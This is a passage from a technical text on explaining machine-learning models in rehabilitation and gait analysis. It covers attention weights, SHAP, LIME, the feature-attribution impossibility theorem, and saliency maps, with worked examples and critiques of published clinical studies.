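Here each a is an attention weight and each v is what the network has computed for that moment. Developers often display the weights as a heat map. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes attention as indicating which parts of the input the model weighted most heavily.

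Attention weights show how heavily the network weighted each moment in one averaging step. This gives them an advantage over an imitation model, because the network itself uses these weights. The dispute is about whether they explain the final output. Suppose a network gives reaching for the cup a weight of 0.7, grasping 0.2 and lifting 0.1, and the values they multiply are 0, 5 and 1. The result is 1.1, and grasping supplies 1.0 of it. A heat map of the weights would direct the therapist to the reach, which contributed nothing. In a network with several layers, the value for one moment also contains information from other moments, so even a high weight on the grasp may partly reflect something that happened earlier.

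Rudin shows how little an attention map can reveal. For a photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A therapist who saw only the map for the correct answer would probably find it convincing. It is safer to use attention to choose where to test the model, for instance by changing the highlighted part of a recording and scoring it again. Kuschel and colleagues used a transformer to detect seizures and explained it through the signal's components instead of the model's attention weights.

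### When a readable model stops being readable

Size is the most obvious limit on a model's interpretability. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* limits its emergency-care rules to fewer than ten logical steps so that doctors can apply them on the spot.

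The decision trees of Liaw and colleagues have at most five levels, so a therapist could check one surprising subscore, but she is unlikely to check a patient's total. Each tree gives one subscore for one pair of strides. The system averages these results over all of a patient's strides and then adds up six subscores. The test patients had about eight pairs of strides each, so tracing one patient's total means following more than 40 paths.

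Someone can also read the weights in a linear model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In the cerebral palsy model, the hip has smaller weights than the knee and ankle, but this does not mean that hip movement matters little in cerebral palsy. A model that used the hip alone still separated people with and without the condition 86% of the time. The hip adds little once the knee and ankle are in the model, because the three joints move together.

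A readable rule can still depend on inputs from an opaque model. Suppose the man with the cup is scored by this rule: "If the trunk moves forward more than 10 centimetres, subtract one point." With reflective markers, the distance is measured. With an ordinary camera, it comes from a pose estimator, a neural network that estimates where the joints are from the pixels. If a loose shirt or the man's raised arm causes the estimator to register a lean that never happened, the rule will subtract a point, and reading the rule will not reveal the error.

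Drawing the estimated skeleton over the video would let the therapist see whether the chest point stays in place. The developer should also compare the estimated distances with marker-based measurements, including in patients who lean, wear a brace or have a hand that stays closed.

*No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need explaining, partly because nobody has a rigorous definition of "interpretable". A buyer would therefore learn more from a trial than from the label, by giving three therapists the model and a new patient's measurements and seeing whether they can work out the score.

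### Validation in place of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for decisions about individual patients, but draw a different conclusion. They want developers to validate models rigorously on data from both the original setting and elsewhere, and they caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

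Holm sets out their reasoning. A heat map shows which area mattered but not what about it mattered, and clinicians tend to fill this gap with whatever they find important. Medicine also accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, if good trials show they work. On this view, a therapist can rely on an opaque score if studies in varied groups of patients have shown it is accurate and improves care.

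Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that explanations are hardest to interpret for images, because a highlighted patch of pixels has no fixed meaning. A clinician can judge whether a named feature, such as blood glucose, makes sense for the patient. By the same reasoning, "elbow extension" is easier to question than a red patch on a video of an arm. They also argue that explanation can complement validation. Every medical model needs thorough testing, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial.

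Validation measures a model's accuracy across a group, which may differ from its accuracy for the one patient a therapist is treating, and more testing cannot remove this limit. Suppose a scoring model is right for 180 of 200 test patients, or 90%, but for only 10 of the 20 who wear an arm brace, or 50%. Separate results for brace users would expose this problem, but no study can report separately on every combination of brace, pain, camera angle and unusual technique.

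Liaw and colleagues found a case of this kind. Their trees gave two patients much lower total scores than the experts had, which made the patients look less impaired than they were. The researchers traced the errors to the patients' unusual walking speeds, which had distorted the leg and arm subscores. A therapist could not have spotted either error from the overall figure of 82%.

Validation also doesn't give the therapist anything to discuss with the patient. Holm discusses the example of an opaque system that recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with cancer. Telling her that the system is usually right doesn't help her weigh this operation against the alternatives. The same problem arises in rehabilitation when a system predicts that a man will probably not regain the use of his hand. He may want to know whether the prediction depends on his age or on a weak grip measured on a bad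 day, which the therapist could measure again. Even with a good explanation, the therapist would still have to find out what he values and which effort he thinks is worthwhile.

### Data, sample size and stakes

The strongest reason to start with an interpretable model is that the inputs are named features, such as age, a Fugl-Meyer score and walking speed. A team using such inputs should need convincing evidence before accepting an opaque model. The case for an opaque network is stronger with raw muscle signals or video, where it may be the only accurate option. Training an interpretable model on features computed from the same recordings is still worthwhile, because without that comparison the team can't tell how much accuracy the network adds.

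Small samples make that comparison difficult. Flexible models can fit the peculiarities of a few patients, which favours simpler models. But decision trees built from few patients are also unstable, and a slightly different group may produce a tree with different questions. Small test sets also make it hard to tell whether a small difference in accuracy is real. With 35 test patients, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a five-point lead for the network is a weak reason to give up readability.

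The stakes depend on what happens after the output, and on whether anyone can catch a mistake:

- **An exercise score shown beside the video.** The therapist can compare it with what she sees, so a well-validated opaque model may be acceptable.
- **A forecast that helps decide who gets a rehabilitation place.** An error may cost a patient months of therapy before anyone notices it, and someone may have to justify the decision. This is where Rudin's argument is most persuasive, especially as such forecasts often use a few clinical measurements.
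- **A powered hand brace.** It acts before anyone could read an explanation. Patients are better protected by thorough testing, limits on force and an easy way to stop it, although engineers may still use explanations while developing it.

Rudin has proposed a policy that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Buyers can ask manufacturers for the same figure. Manufacturers may not have it, because most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019). A manufacturer without that figure has not shown that its product needs to be opaque.

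## Explaining scores computed from movement features with SHAP and LIME

A team that keeps an opaque model can still explain its scores, most easily when the inputs are named measurements such as trunk lean or step length. The usual explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each measurement a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis* (Xiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies, of which 11 computed these numbers with SHAP and four with LIME. The two methods measure different things, and a SHAP value also depends on a comparison group that a chart of the values may omit.

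### Dividing a score among three movements

Suppose a model uses trunk lean (T), shoulder elevation (S) and elbow extension (E) to estimate the probability that the man reaching for his cup is compensating. Its output is 0.80 for him and averages 0.30 for a reference group. SHAP divides the difference of 0.50 among the three measurements.

To do this, the software needs the model's output, v, for every combination of known measurements. For instance, v(TS) is the output when the model has his trunk lean and shoulder elevation but not his elbow extension.

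| Known | none | T | S | E | TS | TE | SE | TSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Trunk lean adds 0.30 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.60), but only 0.20 if the model already has shoulder elevation (from 0.50 to 0.70). Neither figure has a better claim to be its share. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley, who was working on how the players in a game should split a joint gain, proposed averaging over every possible order:

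φᵢ = (1 / N!) × Σ [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, N is the number of features, and the sum runs over all N! orders. Three features have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

| Order | T adds | S adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, E | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T, E, S | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S, T, E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S, E, T | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
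| E, T, S | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| E, S, T | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

The three averages add up to 0.50, so the man's score is 0.30 + 0.275 + 0.150 + 0.075 = 0.80. Trunk lean accounts for more than half of the difference.

This calculation took eight values of v, and the number doubles with every extra feature. Sixteen gait measurements need 65,536 values, and the 680 features in the stroke study by Liaw and colleagues would need more than any computer could compute. Software therefore evaluates a sample of the combinations, or uses shortcuts for models made of decision trees.

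### Filling in a missing measurement

A trained model needs a number for every input, so the software can't find v(T) by leaving out the man's shoulder and elbow values. The common solution, called interventional SHAP, is to replace them with other people's values. The software keeps his trunk lean of 12 centimetres, takes the shoulder and elbow values of someone in the reference group, runs the model, repeats this with other people, and averages the outputs. If three people's values gave outputs of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, v(T) would be 0.60.

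Conditional SHAP takes shoulder and elbow values only from people whose trunk lean is similar to his, or estimates those values statistically. The two versions agree when the measurements are independent, which joint angles rarely are. You can't tell from the software's name which version it uses. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the widely used KernelSHAP is in theory meant to compute the conditional values but draws its samples as if the features were independent.

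### Compared with whom?

The effect of the reference group is easiest to see in a model that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the interventional SHAP value for such a model as

share = weight × (patient's value − reference group's average)

Suppose each centimetre of trunk lean adds 0.02 to the probability of compensation. The averages below are invented, though the patients' average is close to what Jose and colleagues measured.

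| Reference group | Average lean | Share of trunk lean for a man who leans 12 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 3 cm | 0.02 × (12 − 3) = 0.18 |
| Other stroke patients | 12 cm | 0.02 × (12 − 12) = 0 |
| The man's own reaches with his unaffected arm | 4 cm | 0.02 × (12 − 4) = 0.16 |

All three shares are correct. The zero means that he leans as much as the average patient, but a therapist could easily take it to mean that leaning didn't affect his score. SHAP commonly uses the training data as the reference, so a model trained on stroke patients will produce the misleading zero unless someone changes the reference. Healthy adults or the patient's other arm are better references for judging impairment. Using the other arm also keeps body size and age the same.

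Kumar and colleagues say that a set of Shapley values explains why the patient got this output rather than the reference average. They add that the average may be a strange comparison for anyone. If half the reference group score close to 0 and half close to 0.60, nobody in the group scores near the average of 0.30.

A clinic that compares explanations from week to week also needs to keep the reference group fixed, because changing it can change the shares attributed to each feature even when the patient moves the same way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for published studies that would make researchers state assumptions such as the choice of reference group.

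### LIME, step by step

LIME examines what happens when this patient's own measurements change slightly. It works in four steps:

1. **Perturb.** The software makes perhaps 100 altered copies of the man's measurements, with a little more or less trunk lean, shoulder elevation and elbow extension, and runs the model on each.
2. **Weight.** Copies that resemble the original count for more. A common formula is weight = e^(−distance² / width²), with all features on a common scale.
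3. **Fit.** The software finds the simple additive formula that comes closest to the model's outputs. It minimises Σ weight × (model's output − formula's output)², plus a penalty that keeps the formula's coefficients small.
4. **Read.** The coefficients are the explanation.

For the man with the cup, the fitted formula might be

probability ≈ 0.80 + 0.020 × extra lean (cm) + 0.010 × extra shoulder elevation (degrees) − 0.004 × extra elbow extension (degrees)

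Another centimetre of lean therefore raises the probability by about two percentage points when the rest of his movement stays close to what it is now. This figure is a slope, whereas a SHAP value is a difference from a reference group, so the two can look contradictory. Suppose the probability rises until the lean reaches 10 centimetres and then levels off. LIME would give his lean of 12 centimetres a coefficient near zero, because leaning slightly more or less would not change the probability. SHAP would still give it a large value if the reference group were healthy adults.

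The altered copies are random, so two runs of LIME on the same patient can give different coefficients. Dibbern and colleagues warn that this matters particularly for gait data, which has many features, and that researchers need to check the stability of LIME explanations. A developer can run LIME ten times with different random copies and see whether the order of the features holds. The developer also needs to repeat this check with different values for the width in step 2, which sets how different a copy can be and still count, because nobody can determine the right value from the data.

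Permutation importance is the shuffling test that Liaw and colleagues used to rank features across their patients. Xiang and colleagues describe a study that applied it to a model trained on data from people with hip replacements and healthy volunteers, and pelvic tilt ranked highest. Aravindkumar and colleagues mention forecasts of arm recovery that combined it with SHAP and LIME.

### What clinicians learned from the gait studies

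Aghababa and Andrysek (2024), in *Exploration and demonstration of explainable machine learning models*, filmed 21 people with an above-knee amputation, who each walked with two different artificial knees: a Red Cross design and the All-Terrain Knee, which has a mechanism that better controls how the knee bends as the leg swings forward. The researchers took 19 measurements from the video, dropped three that nearly duplicated others, and trained four models to tell which knee a person was wearing. The best model, a random forest, was right 98.3% of the time. In all four models, SHAP ranked the artificial knee's maximum bend and the difference between that and the maximum bend of the person's other knee highest.

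Anyone who knew the mechanism could have predicted this, and the results largely matched an earlier statistical analysis of the same two knees. Cadence, the number of steps per minute, may be the one new finding. It ranked among the more influential features, although the earlier analysis had found only a marginal difference. Aghababa and Andrysek suggest that the older method missed a non-linear effect, which is a reasonable hypothesis but still needs to be tested separately.

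Aghababa and Andrysek also explained the predictions for individual walkers. For one person with the All-Terrain Knee, the symmetry of the bend mattered most, and for another, the amount of bend. SHAP explains only how the model recognised the knee, although Aghababa and Andrysek present such results as insight into how the knee affects a particular person's walking. Since every participant had walked with both prosthetic knees, a clinician could learn more about the knee's effect by subtracting one set of measurements from the other, without any model.

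The reported accuracy may also be too high. The researchers randomly assigned 75% of the data to training and do not mention keeping each person's recordings together. A model has an easier test when its training data already includes how a person walks with each knee than when that person is new to it.

Even the article interprets its own charts inconsistently, linking low values of the knee symmetry index to the All-Terrain Knee in the results but high values in the discussion. If the researchers can confuse the direction, it is understandable that several of the therapists interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to ask how to read a SHAP chart.

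Mittal, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) graded the severity of Parkinson's disease in *Machine learning approach to gait analysis for Parkinson’s disease detection*. Their main dataset has recordings from force sensors under the feet of 93 patients and 73 healthy people. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was right 98.25% of the time on this dataset and 85% of the time on a second one from 26 patients. The article reports that SHAP showed that slower walking, more variable strides and trouble walking while doing a second task were important. Clinicians already associate all three signs with Parkinson's disease. But the article's table of inputs for the main dataset lists only time and foot forces, from which the researchers also calculated the centre of pressure, so clinicians cannot tell from the article whether the model used any of these signs.

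Mittal and colleagues do not describe separating the data by person either. Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026), in *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson’s Disease*, separated the same foot-force recordings by person, and their three neural networks ranked a patient above a healthy person 93% to 94% of the time. Detecting the disease is a different task from grading it, so the gap between the studies doesn't measure how inflated the 98.25% is. Choi and colleagues do warn that using recordings from the same person in both training and testing consistently exaggerates performance.

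Two other studies show how much the length of an explanation can vary. *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson's Disease Classification* distinguished 51 patients from 53 healthy people with 81% accuracy. It took 132 features to account for 95% of the total SHAP importance. That is too many for a therapist to read through, but a chart of the top ten would hide the model's reliance on many others. *Modeling and validation of wearable sensor-based gait parameters in Parkinson's disease patients* needed only seven features to estimate whether a person with Parkinson's disease had cognitive impairment. Shorter steps, slower walking, worse motor scores and a longer illness raised the estimated likelihood of impairment, as most neurologists would expect. Faster turning also raised it, which fits badly with the general slowing and would be worth checking in the recordings.

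So far, SHAP and LIME explanations have mostly shown clinicians signs they already knew, along with a few others to investigate, such as cadence and turning.

### Measurements that move together

Someone who cannot straighten their elbow has to lean to reach a cup, so trunk lean and elbow extension carry much of the same information. This overlap causes problems for every version of SHAP.

Take the earlier example of a model whose score depends on time alone. Suppose the man is one standard deviation above the patients' average in both time and trunk lean, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Let the full effect of his slowness on the score be 1 unit. With conditional SHAP, his time alone accounts for the full unit, his lean alone for 0.8 (because patients who lean this much are usually slow) and both together for 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

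- time: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6
- trunk lean: (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4

So 40% of the credit goes to a measurement that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect in a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 people in an American health survey. Conditional SHAP gave importance to body mass index even though they had left it out of the model.

Credit also depends on how many versions of a measurement the developer includes. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for an exact duplicate. For the trunk and shoulder values from the first example, without the elbow, conditional SHAP gives trunk lean 0.250 and shoulder elevation 0.150. If the developer records shoulder elevation in both degrees and centimetres, trunk lean falls to 0.233 and each shoulder measurement gets 0.083, so a movement can drop down the ranking just because it was measured twice.

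Interventional SHAP would correctly assign trunk lean a value of zero in a model that uses time alone. But it also runs the model on combinations of features that no body could produce, such as the man's bent elbow with a healthy adult's upright trunk, which would leave his hand well short of the cup. The training data contained no such reach, so the model's output is a guess, and SHAP includes that guess in its average. The features used by Aghababa and Andrysek would cause the same problem. If an artificial knee bends 72 degrees and the other knee 60, the symmetry index is about 18. Changing the artificial knee's bend to 60 degrees while keeping the index at 18 creates a contradiction, because two knees that bend equally have an index of 0. Shuffling features to compute permutation importance also creates impossible patients.

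Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Chen and colleagues reply that each is right for a different purpose. To test this, they changed loan applicants' features one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because it included only features the model used. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of those 40 genes. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends choosing the version according to its purpose.

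By this reasoning, a therapist who asks why the model gave a score needs interventional SHAP, while a researcher who wants to know which movements go with compensation across many patients may prefer conditional SHAP. The reply is convincing about which version to use, but it doesn't solve the problem of the impossible reaches.

Retraining can also change the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features cannot be separated. But that average describes at least 25 models, and a clinic probably uses only one. Combining trunk lean and elbow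 extension into a single share for "reaching strategy" would avoid ranking them against each other, and a therapist has to examine them together anyway.

### When a large share misleads

Kumar and colleagues also object to using Shapley values as advice. In their example, a model computes the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, but a reader could take the large positive value to mean that raising x would help. Cadence could behave like this in a gait model that penalises both shuffling and hurrying.

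In other models, the shares carry very little information. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, Shapley values split the result equally among the features, regardless of their size. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues trace this to one of the conditions that make the Shapley value unique. Two are hard to dispute: features that always add the same amount get the same share, and a feature that never changes the output gets nothing. The remaining condition, additivity, requires that when two models are added together, their shares add up too. Additivity suits a model that sums its inputs, but it gives little guidance about a model in which an elbow problem matters only if the trunk is also weak.

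More computing power would not remove these difficulties. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, though it does not show that this is common in clinical models.

### The impossibility theorem and what to do about it

A therapist may want to know whether leaning a little less would lower the man's probability of compensation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP cannot be relied on to answer this. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the patient's output and the reference average. Linearity requires that, if a model sums a separate effect for each feature, each attribution depends only on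 that feature's own effect. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist.

Two invented models that use only trunk lean illustrate the reason. For leans between 10 and 14 centimetres, both give the same score, which is 0.80 at 12 centimetres and rises by 0.02 with every centimetre. At the healthy reference lean of 3 centimetres, model A gives 0.30 and model B gives 0.95. The SHAP value of the man's 12-centimetre lean is therefore 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50 in A and 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 in B. Leaning slightly less would improve his score equally in both models, but the signs are opposite because SHAP also depends on the models' scores at the reference lean, which is far from his own.

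Bilodeau and colleagues showed that when a type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, someone can always construct models that behave in opposite ways near the patient and still receive the same attribution. Any rule for reading the local effect from the attribution therefore obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule for interpreting attributions is right at least 90% of the time for every model of one kind, the highest accuracy it can guarantee for models of the opposite kind is 10%. Guessing without the attribution could give the same guarantees.

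This is a worst case, and real training may not produce such awkward models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanations could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was near chance. None of the datasets recorded patients' movement, and the experiments left out tree-based models, which the gait studies often used. SHAP may do better with such data and models, but a buyer should ask for evidence.

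The theorem also has exceptions. In a model that sums weighted inputs, SHAP gives the right direction once the reader accounts for whether the patient is above or below the reference average. The theorem also doesn't affect SHAP's intended use, which is to explain how the man's score comes to differ from the reference group's. It is a mistake to treat that explanation as a prediction of what would happen if he moved differently.

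For that prediction, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on altered inputs. In their experiments, they found the correct answer by running it on 20 values of a feature, spread over a tenth of the feature's range in each direction. An engineer can do the same with trunk lean in seconds and give the therapist a graph of the score against centimetres of lean. Guaranteeing a level of accuracy takes more runs. In their example, checking ten features with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000, which is still practical for a small model. The altered reach must still be physically possible for the man, though. If he leans less and still touches the cup, his elbow has to straighten further, so the engineer should change both measurements together.

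## Explaining models that read raw movement and gesture signals

An engineer can plot a score against trunk lean because trunk lean is a single number, but a network that reads the whole recording has no single input like this to vary. The squat recording described earlier has 30,078 values. Moving the left ankle in one frame would create a jump that no patient could make, and the score would barely change. Explanation methods for these networks therefore usually work backwards from the score through the layers to assign an importance value to each part of the recording. A saliency map shows these values drawn over the signal.

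Four common methods for making such maps are plain gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. They can mark different moments of the same movement, even when applied to the same network.

### One reach, four maps

Suppose a tiny network reads the trunk lean of the man with the cup at four moments of his reach: 0, 4, 12 and 8 centimetres. It handles the moments in pairs. Filter A adds the two leans in a pair. Filter B adds them, subtracts 10, and gives zero if the result is negative. The score is the total from A minus the total from B:

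- first pair: A = 0 + 4 = 4, B = 0
- second pair: A = 12 + 8 = 20, B = 20 − 10 = 10
- score = (4 − 0) + (20 − 10) = 14

A pair can therefore add at most 10 points, however far the man leans.

The plain gradient is the slope of the score at each moment, or how much the score would rise with one more centimetre of lean:

importance of xᵢ = ∂score / ∂xᵢ

The slope is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second, because in the second A and B rise together and cancel out. The map therefore leaves the deepest lean blank. Like a LIME coefficient near zero, the blank means only that leaning slightly less at that moment would not change the score.

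Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, here an upright trunk, and blends it step by step into the real recording. It averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

importance of xᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂score / ∂xᵢ at b + s(x − b)] ds

Here b is the baseline and s runs from 0 (upright) to 1 (the real reach). Halfway along, the second pair's leans are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The slope is 1 up to that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.5, and the pair's two moments get 12 × 0.5 = 6 and 8 × 0.5 = 4. The first pair gets 0 and 4. The four values add up to 14, the full difference between the reach's score and the baseline's score of 0. A common shortcut multiplies each input by its plain gradient. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes this as a special case of integrated gradients that considers only the end of the path.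 For this reach, the shortcut would give 0, 4, 0 and 0.

LRP treats the score as an amount to hand back, layer by layer. Each unit splits its share R among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to unit k in the next layer. For the second pair, A receives +20 and B receives −10. Each splits its amount between the third and fourth moments in the ratio 12 to 8, so the third gets 12 − 6 = 6 and the fourth gets 8 − 4 = 4. This version ignores the constant that B subtracts. Another version counts the constant as an input, so the constant receives 10 points and the two deepest leans receive nothing.

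Grad-CAM explains the output of a convolutional layer, which slides the same filters along the signal. It gives each filter Fₖ a weight cₖ, the average slope of the score with respect to that filter's outputs, and keeps only positive totals:

cₖ = average over positions of ∂score / ∂Fₖ(position)

map(position) = max(0, Σₖ cₖ × Fₖ(position))

Filter A has a weight of 1 and filter B a weight of −1, so the map is 4 for the first pair and 10 for the second. The software then stretches these two values over the four moments.

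| Method | 0 cm | 4 cm | 12 cm | 8 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| LRP, ignoring the constant | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Grad-CAM marks the first moment although the man was sitting upright, because it cannot separate the two moments in a pair.

### What each method needs

All four methods need access to the network's internals. A hospital whose product shows only a score can't run them without the manufacturer's help, though it could still edit a recording and submit it again to see how the score changes.

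| Method | What it needs | How fine the map is |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One backward pass through the network | Every sample of every channel |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline and many backward passes, often 20 to 300 | Every sample of every channel |
| LRP | The weights and outputs of every layer, and a rule for each type of layer | Every sample of every channel |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer | One value for each position in that layer |

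Plain gradients require the least computation of these methods, but in deep networks they can change abruptly from one sample to the next, so the map looks like noise. SmoothGrad reduces this problem by averaging the gradients over several slightly altered copies of the recording. Lee (2024) used gradient maps of this kind to find the important frames in videos of four medically relevant activities.

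Integrated gradients depends on its baseline, much as SHAP depends on its reference group. A baseline of zero means "no force" for a force plate, but for raw camera coordinates it would put every joint at the same point in space. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also covers integrated gradients, so the method's values cannot reliably predict how a small change in the movement would affect the model's output.

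Grad-CAM's coarseness can matter a great deal in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) explains that software resizes a Grad-CAM map to the length of the signal and uses it to identify stretches of the recording. A gait network in *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues, 2019) takes 606 numbers as input, but its last convolutional layer has only 48 positions. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would have about one value for every 12 numbers, and each value would draw on 42 neighbouring numbers, or two fifths of one force curve. The filters in Anastasiev and colleagues' gesture network cover all the muscle channels at once, so Grad-CAM could show when the signal mattered but not which electrode it came from.

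### A map over a step

A force plate records each step as three curves, one each for sideways, forward-backward and vertical force. The vertical curve rises as the leg takes the body's weight, dips as the body passes over the foot, and rises again as the foot pushes off. Slijepcevic and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to colour these curves, with warm colours for parts that support the classification, cool colours for parts that count against it, and black for parts that have no effect.

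Their data came from 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy people, who each walked across the plates five times. The researchers resampled every step to 101 points and joined the six curves from both feet into one row of 606 numbers. They kept each person's recordings together in either the training set or the test set. A convolutional network told patients from healthy people with 88% accuracy, compared with 68% for always answering "patient". It was much worse at telling hip, knee and ankle disorders apart (51%, compared with 39% for always giving the most common answer), and the researchers did not analyse the maps for that task.

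With the forces in their original proportions, the map was brightest on the two humps and the valley of the affected leg. One expert with more than ten years' experience in gait analysis found the network's maps after rescaling clinically meaningful. They highlighted phases in which the leg absorbs weight or pushes the body forward, both of which are affected by pain, stiffness and weakness. However, the patients walked more slowly than the healthy group, and slow walking flattens the humps and the valley even in a healthy person, so the map cannot show whether the network detected a knee problem or a slower pace. The researchers acknowledge that speed and body mass can alter the curves.

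The researchers also compared the map with a statistical test of where the two groups' curves differed. The map and the test results agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73 after rescaling. This gives the map some support, since a network trained to separate two groups will tend to use the places where they differ. The support is limited, though, because a plot of the group differences would match the test results perfectly without any reference to the network.

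The published maps also don't explain individual patients. Each one averages over everyone in a group and explains the correct answer, even where the network gave the wrong one. Individual maps can differ considerably between people. In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* (2018), where networks recognised people by their walk, the sideways force at about 10% of the stride mattered most for one person and the vertical force at about 90% for another.

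A simpler model would have worked equally well here. A linear support vector machine, which multiplies each of the patient's 606 numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, was right 88.4% of the time. Each product is that number's exact contribution to the total, and calculating it requires none of the choices that LRP does.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the most common method for neural networks in the review by Xiang and colleagues, which lists seven gait studies that used it. Three of those studies recorded only healthy people. Four studies used Grad-CAM, including one with 34 long-term stroke survivors and 30 healthy people. Its researchers linked the regions Grad-CAM highlighted to a compensatory tilt of the pelvis while the foot is on the ground.

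### Rescaling the signal moves the colours

The vertical force in a step exceeds body weight, while the sideways force is usually only about a twentieth of it. Slijepcevic and colleagues trained their models once with the forces in their original proportions and once with every curve rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Rescaling barely changed the network's accuracy, from 87.8% to 88.0%, but it changed the relevance map considerably. Without rescaling, nearly all the relevance was in the vertical force, but with it, large parts of both horizontal forces were also marked as relevant, especially about 20% and 80% of the way through the foot's contact with the ground.

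Both maps may be accurate, since they explain two separately trained networks. Small input values have little influence when training begins, so the first network probably learned not to use the horizontal forces. The researchers recommend rescaling because the resulting map makes more clinical sense. That is a reason to prefer the second network if clinicians want it to use data from the whole step, but it doesn't show that the first map is inaccurate.

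To see whether the horizontal forces were necessary, the researchers replaced them with zeros and retrained the models. The convolutional network's accuracy at telling patients from healthy people fell by only 0.3 percentage points after rescaling. The largest drop for any model was 5 points, in separating knee patients from healthy people, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Much of the information in the bright regions was therefore also available elsewhere. The test can't show whether the original network used the horizontal forces, because retraining produces a different network.

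Rescaling also changes the meaning of zero. In the original vertical force curve, zero means no force, but after rescaling, no force becomes −1 and zero is a force halfway up the range. LRP usually multiplies values by weights, so a moment with almost no force can receive a large share of the relevance because its value is now close to −1. This may partly explain why two of the three models had their highest vertical-force relevance in the first and last 5% of the step, when the foot has barely landed or is about to leave the ground. The researchers suggest unsteady balance and measurement noise as possible reasons.

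A clinic that compares a patient's maps over several months should check that the software scales every recording with the same limits. If the software sets new limits for each session, one unusually hard step could change the colours of all the other steps in that session.

### A map over a skeleton

For exercise videos, a map typically has one row for each joint and one column for each frame. Lee and Choy (2023), in *Exploring a Gradient-Based Explainable AI Technique for Time-Series Data*, tested whether such a map could find the moments when a patient compensates. They used 300 recordings of arm exercises by 15 stroke survivors, half with the affected arm and half with the other. For each frame, a simple neural network received each joint's distance from its starting position. The training labels indicated only whether a recording contained compensation, not when it occurred.

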